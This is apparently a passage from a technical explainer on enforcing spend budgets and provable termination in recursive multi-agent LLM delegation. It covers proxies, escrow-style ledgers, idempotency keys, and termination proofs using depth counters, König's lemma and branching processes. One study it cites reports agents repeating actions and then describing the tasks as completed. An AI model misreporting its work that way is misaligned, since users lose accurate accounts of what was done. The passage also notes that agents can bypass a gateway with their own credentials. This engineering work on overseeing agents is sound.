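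A proxy receives calls from many machines as separate requests, so the session-wide cap described in LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* works only if every call in the session carries the same label. The proxy can refuse unlabelled calls, but if a subagent's harness creates a new label, it gets a new allowance. Unlike LiteLLM's ordinary budgets, this cap adds up costs after each call, so simultaneous subagents can overshoot it. The counter also expires after an hour by default, so an overnight run may receive several allowances.

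Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a proxy that tracks each developer's total spending. The proxy also checks recorded spending before a request and adds the cost afterwards. If a developer runs two trees at once, they share one limit, so one tree can use all of it and leave nothing for the other.

The provider's account limits are the hardest to evade because they count every paid call on the account, whichever program makes it. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes monthly limits for an organisation or a project, and Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes similar limits for organisations and workspaces. A user could approximate a tree-wide limit by giving a large job its own project. OpenAI warns that spending can slightly exceed the limit because enforcement is not instantaneous.

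If the provider also runs the agents, it can see the whole tree without labels. In Anthropic's *Session budgets*, all agents in a session share one budget, which covers model use, web searches and running time. The platform checks the total before each request, so each agent can still finish a call it has already started when the budget runs out. In Anthropic's example, a session with a 50-cent budget pauses at 53 cents. The user can then raise the budget, and the agents continue where they stopped.

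Khan recommends combining a provider limit with reservations inside the program. For a $5 job, the program could reserve from a $5 balance, while a $10 project limit at the provider catches any calls that bypass the reservations. The project limit would act only after an expensive mistake, but it would still work if the program's own accounting failed.

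## Keeping budgets correct after crashes, timeouts and lost messages

A harness that reserves money for an action also has to decide when to release that money. This is simple if a reply arrives with the real cost. If no reply arrives, the action may have failed or only the reply may have been lost, so releasing the money too early can lead to overspending.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example in which a user allows two paid actions and the root agent gives one each to subagents A and B:

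1. B makes a payment with its own unit.
2. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. After a timeout, the harness assumes that A has died and refunds A's unit to the parent.
4. B spends the refunded unit.
5. A's original payment completes.

The agents have now made three payments with permission for two. The parent never handed out more than it had, so the rule that children's budgets must fit within the parent's did not prevent the error. A longer timeout would make the error rarer, but a payment can always complete just after the timeout ends.

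### Why checking first is not enough

Before making a second payment, an agent could check whether the first went through, but this works only if the first has completed by then. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on simulated services, with tasks such as billing customers and announcing software releases. When an action had completed and only the reply was lost, the strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the request was still in progress, the check found nothing, and they repeated the action in 56% of runs. Users may not notice the duplicates, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of all runs that had one.

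Li also proves that checking cannot solve the problem unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in progress. An agent that always finishes its task must eventually retry if its first request never arrived. A delayed request looks the same to the agent, so it retries in that case too, and both requests take effect. In tests with delays of 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour per run prevented fewer duplicates than the repeated-key method described below.

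### Holding the charge until there is proof

Zhu and Wang's remedy has four parts:

1. **Every unit has one owner.** As in Khan's library, a parent can no longer spend units that it has given to a subagent. A set of units that an agent holds is called a credit.
2. **The harness saves a reservation before it sends a request.** The record, which survives a crash, includes the details of the payment and the most it can cost. In a second save, just before sending, the harness marks the units as quarantined, which means that the payment may happen.
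3. **Every attempt at the same payment carries the same key.** All requests pass through a gateway, a program that controls access to the payment service. If the gateway has already accepted a payment with that key, it returns the recorded result and doesn't pay again.
4. **The charge stays until there is proof.** A valid receipt turns it into spending. A full refund requires proof that the payment did not happen and cannot happen later. A timeout or a crash changes nothing.

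In the example, A's unit would stay quarantined after the lost reply, so B would have nothing left to spend. A's late payment would be the second of the two payments the user allowed.

The key alone would not have prevented the overspending, because B's extra payment was a different payment with its own key. Keys prevent an agent from accidentally repeating its own action. When Li let agents attach a key to every action, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key on the first attempt or changed it on a retry, so it is safer for the harness to attach the keys.

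Before the gateway certifies that it never accepted a payment, it installs a "fence", which makes it reject any new request that uses A's old credit. Without the fence, a delayed request could arrive after the gateway had checked its records and still be accepted. The fence alone is not enough for a refund, because it does not cancel a payment that the gateway accepted earlier.

### The ledger equation

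At any moment, every unit of the budget is in exactly one of six buckets:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

| Bucket | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Available | Units that an agent can spend or delegate |
| In transit | Units on their way to an agent whose records are in another database, which neither side can spend yet |
| Reserved | Units set aside for a request that has not been sent |
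| Quarantined | Units for a request that may have been sent and whose outcome is unknown |
| Committed | Units that a receipt shows were spent |
| Forfeited | Units that an administrator has given up on because nobody can establish the outcome |

With the remedy in place, the example runs as follows. The other two buckets stay empty, and every row adds up to 2.

| Event | Available | Reserved | Quarantined | Committed |
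|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B receive one unit each | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B pays, and the receipt arrives | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The harness reserves A's unit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The harness quarantines the unit and sends A's request | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The reply is lost, and the timeout passes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A's payment completes, and the harness obtains the receipt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The equation holds because all units start in the available bucket and each later step moves units between buckets without copying or deleting any, so the total cannot change. If a crash makes the harness repeat a step, the harness finds the earlier decision in its records and does not move the units again.

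The harness must track reserved and quarantined units separately because it handles them differently after a crash. It can return a reserved unit at once, since its own records prove that the request was never sent. Before returning a quarantined unit, it needs evidence from the gateway.

When a receipt arrives, the harness returns the unused part of the reservation as usual. If the same receipt arrives again, nothing changes, and the harness rejects a second receipt that gives a different cost.

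The equation describes the records, which could add up even if real spending exceeded the limit. To prevent this, every real payment must match exactly one reservation and be no larger than the reserved amount. Then real spending plus the maximum cost of all unresolved payments stays within the budget.

### Subagents with two parents

A subagent can have more than one parent, so delegation does not always form a tree. In the bridge search, the newspaper and council minutes subagents might both send their findings to the same fact-checker. Suppose the root has set aside a single $2 credit for fact-checking, and both parents pass on a reference to it. If the fact-checker counts the credit once for each reference, it will calculate its budget as $4, although only $2 exists.

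Zhu and Wang therefore record who owns the budget separately from who depends on whose work. A second parent can add to a subagent's budget only by transferring units from its own. If the newspaper subagent transfers $2 from its budget and the council minutes subagent transfers $3, the fact-checker has $5.

The harness can merge two credits only if they come from the same original grant and have no units in common. It removes the old credits in the same step that creates the merged one, so nobody can spend them again. If the harness can't do this safely, the fact-checker can keep the credits separate and choose one for each purchase.

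### Why cut-off branches cannot share a unit

If two branches of a delegation tree lose contact while both can still spend the same unit of budget, they may overspend. Zhu and Wang prove this for any system in which messages can be delayed indefinitely, even if no agent crashes.

Suppose one unit is left, it belongs to neither branch, and each branch must approve a request for it without contacting the other. A branch that receives the only request must approve it. If both receive requests while out of contact, each has the same information it would have if the other had received none, so both approve, and two actions use the same unit.

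For both branches to keep working safely, the parent has to give each its own units before they lose contact. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) uses this method for databases with copies in several places. If a counter stands at 40 and must not fall below 10, the 30 available units can be divided equally among three copies. Each copy can then subtract up to 10 without contacting the others. *Just-Right Consistency* (2018) applies the same method to a health system's budget, where a copy contacts the others only when its own share is too small.

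Two subagents on different machines can keep working when the connection between them fails if each has its own $5 budget. If they share a $10 pool instead, any subagent that can't reach the pool's records has to stop. With separate budgets, though, neither can receive the other's unused money until the connection returns.

### Tests of the method

Zhu and Wang tested the rules with model checking, in which a program explores every state that a simplified version of a system can reach. Their main model had two units and two agents and included crashes, timeouts and late payments. The program explored 16,592 distinct states and found no violation. A second program, which they wrote in another language from the same design, found the same number of states. A much smaller model of splitting and merging credits had 21 states and also showed no violation.

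They then broke the rules on purpose. When they allowed refunds after a timeout, the program found a violation within four steps. When they removed two checks on merging at once, four units turned into eight, but this does not show whether either check alone would have been enough.

The crash experiments used two real programs, one for the budget and one for the gateway, each with its own database. Zhu and Wang killed a program nine times across ten test cases, for example just before or after it saved a reservation or accepted a payment. A separate checker found no violation in any of the ten cases. It also detected the fault they introduced by adding refunds after a timeout.

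These tests were small and involved no language model or real payment service. The crash experiments did not cover transfers between databases or merged credits. The proofs apply to systems of any size, but a developer still has to show that each part of the real software follows the rules. Zhu and Wang did not release the test code with the paper, so outsiders can't yet repeat the experiments. Both work for Accentrust, which develops technology for governing agents.

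### Trusted components and frozen money

The method's guarantee depends on the databases, the gateway, the source of the receipts, the recovery program and the software that issues and delegates the budget, but not on the agents or the network. A confused or malicious agent can request any payment, but it cannot create budget or refund itself.

The gateway may be the hardest part to implement correctly. Like a proxy, it can't limit payments that bypass it, such as those an agent makes with its own password for the payment service. It must also prevent any action from costing more than its reservation. The method does not protect users who accidentally issue two grants for the same money, since each grant has its own equation.

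Some services provide receipts but no reliable way to look up a lost result. The harness can still avoid an unsafe refund, but the money may stay quarantined permanently. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the equation holds for the records, but real spending may differ.

This precaution leaves some money unusable. If a budget is $100 and each payment can cost up to $10, three unresolved payments freeze $30, even if none of them went through. A crash just before sending also freezes money, because the harness has already marked the request as possibly sent. A faulty subagent could freeze its whole share by starting payments that never resolve, so Zhu and Wang recommend capping how much each subagent can reserve.

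A lost reply to an ordinary model call usually freezes only a few cents of the budget. For large payments, it makes sense to use a service that can look up the outcome, because a single lost reply could otherwise hold up the rest of the job.

### Older escrow methods and CapLease

Holding money until the outcome is clear is a much older idea than AI agents. In 1986, O'Neil's *The Escrow Transactional Method* compared long-running database operations to a company's international business deal. An escrow officer sets aside only the sum needed for the deal, rather than freezing the company's whole bank account, and returns it only when it is clear that the other party could not have completed the deal in good faith. If the connection fails, only that sum is unavailable. Zhu and Wang add rules for delegation, shared children and payments outside the database.

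*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes CapLease, which starts from a user's confirmation of a particular action, such as a transfer of $500. A permission that works only once does not prevent a second transfer, because an agent that gets no reply can request a new permission. Xu and colleagues tested how often agents repeat a request when its outcome is uncertain, and found that they did so in 39.8% of 10,152 runs across three model families. The rate was 58% when the message confirming a completed action was lost and 46% after a timeout.

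CapLease ties every permission to the user's original confirmation, so a repeated request leads back to the existing record. Each permitted use is issued, then prepared, then committed, and retries carry the same key. If a parent delegates the action, the subagent's allowance comes out of the parent's. Xu and colleagues killed and restarted the software in 12,000 tests and found no duplicate actions when the receiving service recognised repeated keys. Duplicates did occur with a service that didn't recognise them.

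An ordinary ledger on a server, with the same records and rules, worked just as well as CapLease. Unlike Zhu and Wang's method, neither system lets branches that have lost contact keep spending their own shares, and neither merges credits from several parents. But if all the agents can reach the same database, a developer may not need those features, and a single ledger is simpler to build.

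## When recursive delegation can be proved to end

A ledger can show that a delegation tree has stayed within its budget so far, but not whether the tree will stop growing. No method can determine this for every possible tree. Developers can still guarantee that a tree will stop growing if they restrict how agents delegate or have the harness keep count as the tree grows.

### Why no general test exists

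In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The program would loop forever if the procedure predicted that it would finish, and stop if the procedure predicted an endless loop, so the prediction would be wrong in both cases.

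The same limit applies to delegation. For any program, a root agent can run the first step and hand the rest to a subagent, which runs the next step and hands on the remainder, and so on until the program stops. The delegation tree is finite exactly when the program finishes, so a test that worked for every delegation tree would also work for every program.

A single model call always ends, because the model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token and the software caps the number of tokens. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that this guarantee disappears once the call runs in a loop that ends only when the model produces a certain output. One remedy the paper suggests is a global counter that stops the loop after a fixed number of steps.

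They also address the objection that, because real computers have finite memory, someone could in theory check every state a program can reach. But a million bits of memory have 2^1,000,000 possible states, far too many for any computer to check.

Turing's result rules out a test that works for all programs, but people can still prove that particular programs end. Agent developers can choose delegation rules that make this proof easy.

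### A measure that falls at every delegation

The usual proof gives each task a value that falls whenever an agent delegates. The values must come from a well-founded set, meaning one in which no value can keep falling forever. The whole numbers from 0 upwards are well-founded, since a value of 3, for example, can fall at most three times. If negative numbers are allowed, the set is no longer well-founded, because a value can fall to −1, −2, −3 and so on without end.

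A depth counter is the simplest such measure. The root starts with 3, each subagent gets one less than its parent, and an agent with 0 cannot start subagents. No chain can have more than three delegations, whatever the models write. The depth settings in current frameworks work this way.

A step counter can also guarantee that a single agent's loop ends. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) proves that an agent that keeps revising a draft stops within a maximum number of rounds, even if someone chooses the drafts to try to keep it going. The researchers dropped a stronger claim, that successive drafts must converge, and instead measured how often the changes between drafts get smaller.

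Liu (2026) proves a similar result in *λ_A* and checks the proof by computer. If every model call and tool call ends, an agent with a cap of n steps takes at most n steps. At 1 cent per step, a cap of 20 steps limits the cost to 20 cents.

This proof covers a loop, in which each step can lead to at most one further step. In a tree where each step could start two continuations, each with the counter reduced by one, a cap of 20 would allow 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 steps. The work would still end, but it could cost more than $10,000.

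### Counters that go back up

A counter that keeps being reset does not prove that delegation will end. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studies this problem in systems with "repair", where a failure late in the work sends the task back to an agent that had already finished. That agent and those that depend on it then get fresh attempts. If each agent has its own repair limit and a repair also resets the count toward that limit, two agents can restart each other forever without exceeding any limit.

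Their solution is to set a single repair limit for the whole run and never restore it. The measure is the pair (repairs left, attempts left). Pairs are compared by repairs left, and by attempts left only when the repairs are equal. A repair that changes (2, 0) to (1, 12) therefore lowers the pair, even though the attempts left rise from 0 to 12.

With R repairs allowed, the total number of attempts is at most

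(R + 1) × (the sum of all agents' attempt limits).

Three agents with four attempts each and two repairs can therefore make at most 3 × 12 = 36 attempts.

The repair count also has to survive a restart. Bhardwaj and colleagues read it from saved records, and when they removed this safeguard, their test never finished.

A run that reaches its limit may have achieved little. In one test, a worker repaired one faulty record per attempt and could make ten attempts. With 16 faulty records, the loop stopped after the tenth attempt, as expected from the proof, and left six unrepaired. Another loop used up all its attempts on every run because the agent program kept returning empty output.

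### Measuring the size of the task

A depth counter does not depend on the work, so it can stop an agent that still has good reason to delegate. Task size can be the measure instead, if software can determine it.

*The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to answer questions about long texts using recursion that can be proved to end. If a text is short enough, the model reads it directly. Otherwise, ordinary code splits it into k parts, repeats the process on each part and combines the answers. Every part is shorter than the text it came from, so the splitting must end.

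The code can also calculate the number of model calls in advance. For a text of n tokens and a maximum piece of τ tokens, the number is

k^d + 1, where d = ⌈log_k(n/τ)⌉.

The extra call identifies the type of question. Halving a 128,000-token text until no piece exceeds 16,000 tokens takes three rounds and produces eight pieces, so the total is 8 + 1 = 9 calls. The formula applies if code can combine the answers, but tasks such as summarising need further model calls to combine them.

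Roy and colleagues compared this system with Recursive Language Models, in which the model writes its own splitting code. Their system scored higher in 29 of 36 comparisons across nine open models and was three to four times faster. Its disadvantage is that it can only divide work in ways its developers have provided. Unlike a text, a task such as "find out when this bridge opened" has no length to divide.

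### From finite chains to a finite tree

Limiting the length of each chain does not by itself make the tree finite, because the root could keep starting new subagents forever.

König's lemma, a result about trees, supplies the missing condition. If every agent starts only finitely many subagents and no chain of delegations is endless, the whole tree is finite. The proof assumes that the tree is infinite and finds an endless chain:

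1. The root has infinitely many descendants but only finitely many subagents. At least one subagent must therefore have infinitely many descendants, because otherwise the total would be finite.
2. The same reasoning applies to that subagent, so one of its own subagents must also have infinitely many descendants.
3. Repeating this step leads down the tree forever, which contradicts the assumption that no chain is endless.

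Suppose a depth counter allows two layers of subagents. The root starts three subagents, which start zero, two and five of their own. The tree then has 1 + 3 + 7 = 11 agents and cannot grow once they have all finished. But the lemma does not give this number in advance, because the third subagent could have started 5 million instead of five and the tree would still have been finite.

### Replacing a task with smaller tasks

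Delegation can make the list of unfinished tasks longer, even when every new task is smaller. *Proving Termination with Multiset Orderings* (Dershowitz and Manna, 1978) shows that such a process must still end. A multiset is a collection that can contain the same value more than once, such as {2, 2, 1}. In the paper's ordering, replacing one or more values in a multiset with any finite number of smaller values makes the multiset smaller.

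For example, let a search of a whole region have size 3, a search of one archive size 2, and a search of one box size 1.

| Event | Unfinished tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a search of the region | 3 | 1 |
| An agent divides the region into four archives | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 |
| An agent divides one archive into five boxes | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8 |
| Another archive turns out to be empty | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7 |
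| An agent finishes one box | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6 |

The number of tasks rises from 1 to 8, but the multiset gets smaller at every step. Dershowitz and Manna prove that this cannot continue forever by drawing a tree in which each new task sits below the one it replaces. Sizes fall along every branch, so no branch is endless. Each task also has only finitely many replacements, so the tree is finite by König's lemma. Every event adds at least one node to the tree, because a task that ends without replacements gets a marker below it. There can therefore be only finitely many events.

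Their first example is a railway yard. A program repeatedly picks a train, removes it if it has one car, and otherwise splits it into two shorter trains. Agents could search an archive of 64 boxes in the same way. An agent with one box would search it, and an agent with more would divide them between two subagents.

Here an ordinary number also works as the measure:

2 × (boxes not yet searched) − (tasks not yet handled).

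A split adds one task, and a search removes one box and one task, so either event lowers the number (twice the remaining boxes minus the remaining tasks) by exactly 1. It starts at 2 × 64 − 1 = 127 and ends at 0, so the job takes exactly 127 agents, however unevenly they divide the boxes.

This count depends on shares that do not overlap. If an agent with 64 boxes gave 63 of them to each of two subagents, and every subagent likewise passed all but one of its boxes to each of two more, every task would still be smaller than its parent's. The multiset proof would still apply, but the tree would have 2^64 − 1 agents, or about 18 quintillion. A user needs to know how large the tree can get, not just that it will end.

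### The scope-reduction rule

Ehrlich and Blackman wanted to prevent endless delegation in Volt without a fixed depth limit. They were concerned that an agent could pass its whole task to a subagent with an identical prompt. If each subagent did the same, the chain would continue without any agent doing the work.

Under their rule, a subagent must fill in two fields before starting another, one describing the work it is handing over and one describing the work it will still do itself. If it cannot name any work it is keeping, the harness rejects the call and instructs it to do the work directly.

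Ehrlich and Blackman argue that each delegation must therefore reduce the agent's responsibility. Since responsibility cannot shrink forever, every chain must end with an agent that does the work. They exempt three cases:

- The root, because it has no parent and can appear only once in a chain.
- Read-only agents that explore files, because they cannot start subagents.
- Parallel splits into two or more independent tasks, because siblings do not form a chain with each other.

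The rule probably stops the simplest failure, since an agent that forwards its entire prompt has little to write in the second field. But it does not prove that delegation ends, because a harness's check that the field contains text does not show whether the task has become smaller.

Suppose a subagent has to search the newspapers. It delegates "search the newspapers" and keeps "check the results". Its own subagent delegates "search the newspapers" again and keeps "check the spelling of names". Each agent keeps work it has added to the task instead of part of the task it was given. The search therefore never gets smaller, and the chain can continue without any agent doing it.

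Parallel splits leave another gap. Siblings do not form a chain with each other, but each is one layer below its parent. If subagents can also split work in parallel, a subagent could start two more, giving the whole search to one and a trivial formatting job to the other. The subagent given the search could then do the same, and the rule would never apply.

Agentic-Map, the tool that starts a subagent for every item in a list, has a similar gap because those subagents can use it too. Ehrlich and Blackman have not seen it recurse endlessly and think this is probably because each level works on a smaller unit, for example whole software projects and then the files in each. That would be a decrease, but the harness does not require it.

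They also report no runaway delegation in their evaluation. This is weak evidence for the rule, because the evaluation used OOLONG questions, which Volt handled largely with single model calls that cannot start subagents.

### Shares that shrink forever

Even a truthful declaration may not be enough to prove that delegation ends. If every agent keeps half of its work and delegates the other half, the delegated shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After ten delegations, the share is 1/1,024 of the original task, and an agent can still halve it. Positive fractions are not well-founded, so the shares can keep shrinking forever.

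Setting a smallest unit solves this. If agents can only hand over whole boxes, repeated halving takes 64 boxes to 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the chain ends after six delegations. For work without natural units, the harness can use the budget as the measure and block any subagent that would start with fewer than, say, 10,000 tokens. An agent with 100,000 tokens could then pass on 50,000, the next 25,000 and the next 12,500, but the fourth delegation would be 6,250, which is below the minimum.

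A harness could also make the scope-reduction rule measurable. It could number the 64 boxes and accept a delegation only if the subagent's list of boxes is a smaller part of its parent's list and doesn't overlap with any sibling's list, including those of siblings that have finished. A chain could then have at most 63 delegations, and the whole tree at most 127 agents. Code can compare the lists, so the guarantee would not depend on how an agent describes its work.

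### The expected size of a random tree

If no rule forces tasks to shrink, the tree may still tend to die out. A branching process, a standard probability model, describes this case. Each agent independently starts a random number of subagents, with the same average, m, for every agent.

The root starts m subagents on average, those start m² between them, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total, including the root, is

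1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m).

With m = 0.8, this gives 5. The total rises steeply as m approaches 1:

| Average subagents per agent | Expected agents in the tree |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

Individual trees can be much larger than the average. Suppose each agent has a 40% chance of starting two subagents and otherwise starts none, so m is 0.8. The root works alone in 60% of runs, but the standard deviation of the tree's size is about 11 agents, more than twice the average size of 5. A developer who watches a few small runs could easily underestimate the largest ones.

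If the probability of starting two subagents rises to 50%, m is exactly 1. The tree still ends with probability 1, but its expected size is infinite because every layer adds one agent on average. If every agent started exactly one subagent, m would also be 1, but the chain would never end.

Above 1, the tree may grow forever. With a 60% chance of starting two subagents, m is 1.2. Let q be the probability that the tree ends. Either the root starts no subagents, or it starts two and both of their branches end, so

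q = 0.4 + 0.6q².

The solutions are 2/3 and 1, and the smaller one is the probability that a tree ends. One tree in three would therefore never end without an outside limit.

### Why agents do not fit the random model

Real agents do not make independent delegation choices with a fixed average. They often run the same model with similar instructions, so a prompt that makes one agent delegate too much will probably affect the others. If a search service fails, many agents may start replacement subagents at once. Delegation also varies with the task. The agents that Gandhi and colleagues trained built deeper trees for harder crafting tasks.

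Averaging m over many requests can therefore be misleading. Suppose m is 0.5 for nine requests out of ten and 1.5 for the tenth. The expected tree size is infinite, because the trees for the tenth request can grow forever, but the average m of 0.6 would suggest an expected size of 2.5 agents.

The formula can still give an upper bound when there is some dependence between agents. The expected total is at most 5 if every agent's expected number of subagents stays at or below 0.8, whatever has happened earlier in the run. This condition is hard to establish for a language model because one unusual document or error message may change how it delegates.

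In *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, Wang applies the same formula to just the agents permitted to take irreversible actions. Suppose each of these agents generates three candidates on average, and each candidate has a 20% chance of receiving permission. Each permitted agent then has 0.6 permitted successors on average, so the expected total number of permitted agents is 2.5.

Wang's main theorem shows that the risk budget limits the probability of harm, even for an infinite tree. Despite its title, the paper does not prove that spawning ends. Wang regards the branching model as a diagnostic tool, not a literal description of real agents, and warns that agents in a sealed test environment could still use unlimited computing power. Developers therefore need separate limits on computing power and on the number of agents running at once.

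### Three separate guarantees

A claim that delegation "terminates" can mean that every agent's loop ends, that the tree is finite, or that its size or cost has a known maximum. These guarantees come from different limits. The table applies when every model or tool call ends and each step can start only finitely many subagents.

| Limits in force | Every loop ends | The tree is finite | Maximum number of agents known |
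|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per agent | Yes | Not guaranteed | No |
| Depth | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | No |
| Steps per agent and depth | Yes | Yes | No |
| Depth and lifetime fan-out | Not guaranteed | Yes | Yes |
| Steps per agent, depth and lifetime fan-out | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A step limit alone doesn't guarantee that delegation ends, because each agent can start one successor and finish, and the chain can continue forever. Limits on depth and fan-out alone eventually stop the tree from growing, but two of its agents can still exchange messages without end. Limiting both steps and depth makes the tree finite by König's lemma, but a single step can still launch thousands of subagents in a loop.

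Some systems calculate the maximum cost before the work starts. *FAOPs* (2026) describes a compiler for agent workflows that does this, starting with the lowest-level tasks and working up. Suppose a searcher can make at most six calls at 5 cents each, so each run costs at most 30 cents. If a coordinator can run the searcher four times and spend 20 cents itself, the job costs at most $1.40. Every retry and error handler also needs a limit, and the bound guarantees only that the job will finish or report a failure.

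This calculation requires that no workflow can call itself, even through other workflows. The coordinator can call the searcher, so the searcher can't call the coordinator. The method gives a clear bound because it rules out open-ended recursion.

### How a budget limits the size of the tree

A tree-wide budget can provide a known maximum without ruling out recursion. Let B be the budget and c the minimum cost of each agent. If the tree has N agents, they have cost at least N × c. The harness never lets the total exceed B, so

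N ≤ B/c.

If the budget is $5 and each agent costs at least 1 cent, the tree can contain at most 500 agents, including the root. The proof does not depend on how the models delegate, whether their choices are independent or whether their tasks get smaller. A cap on the total number of agents is a special case in which the budget is the number of agents allowed and each agent uses one unit.

The minimum has to be a fixed amount above zero. If the first agent cost $2.50, the next $1.25 and each later one half as much as the one before, the tree could grow forever without the total reaching $5. If the harness reserves 10 cents for each agent but returns the unused part, only the part it always keeps counts towards c.

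The same argument applies to the agents' loops. If every step costs at least a tenth of a cent, the whole tree can take at most 5,000 steps for $5. The harness has to refuse any step that the remaining budget cannot cover, and restarting the software must not refill the budget.

Agents may spend nothing while they wait, so the deadlocked writer and reviewer could stay in the tree forever with most of the $5 unspent. *FAOPs* therefore requires a time limit for every action, including waiting for a person to reply.
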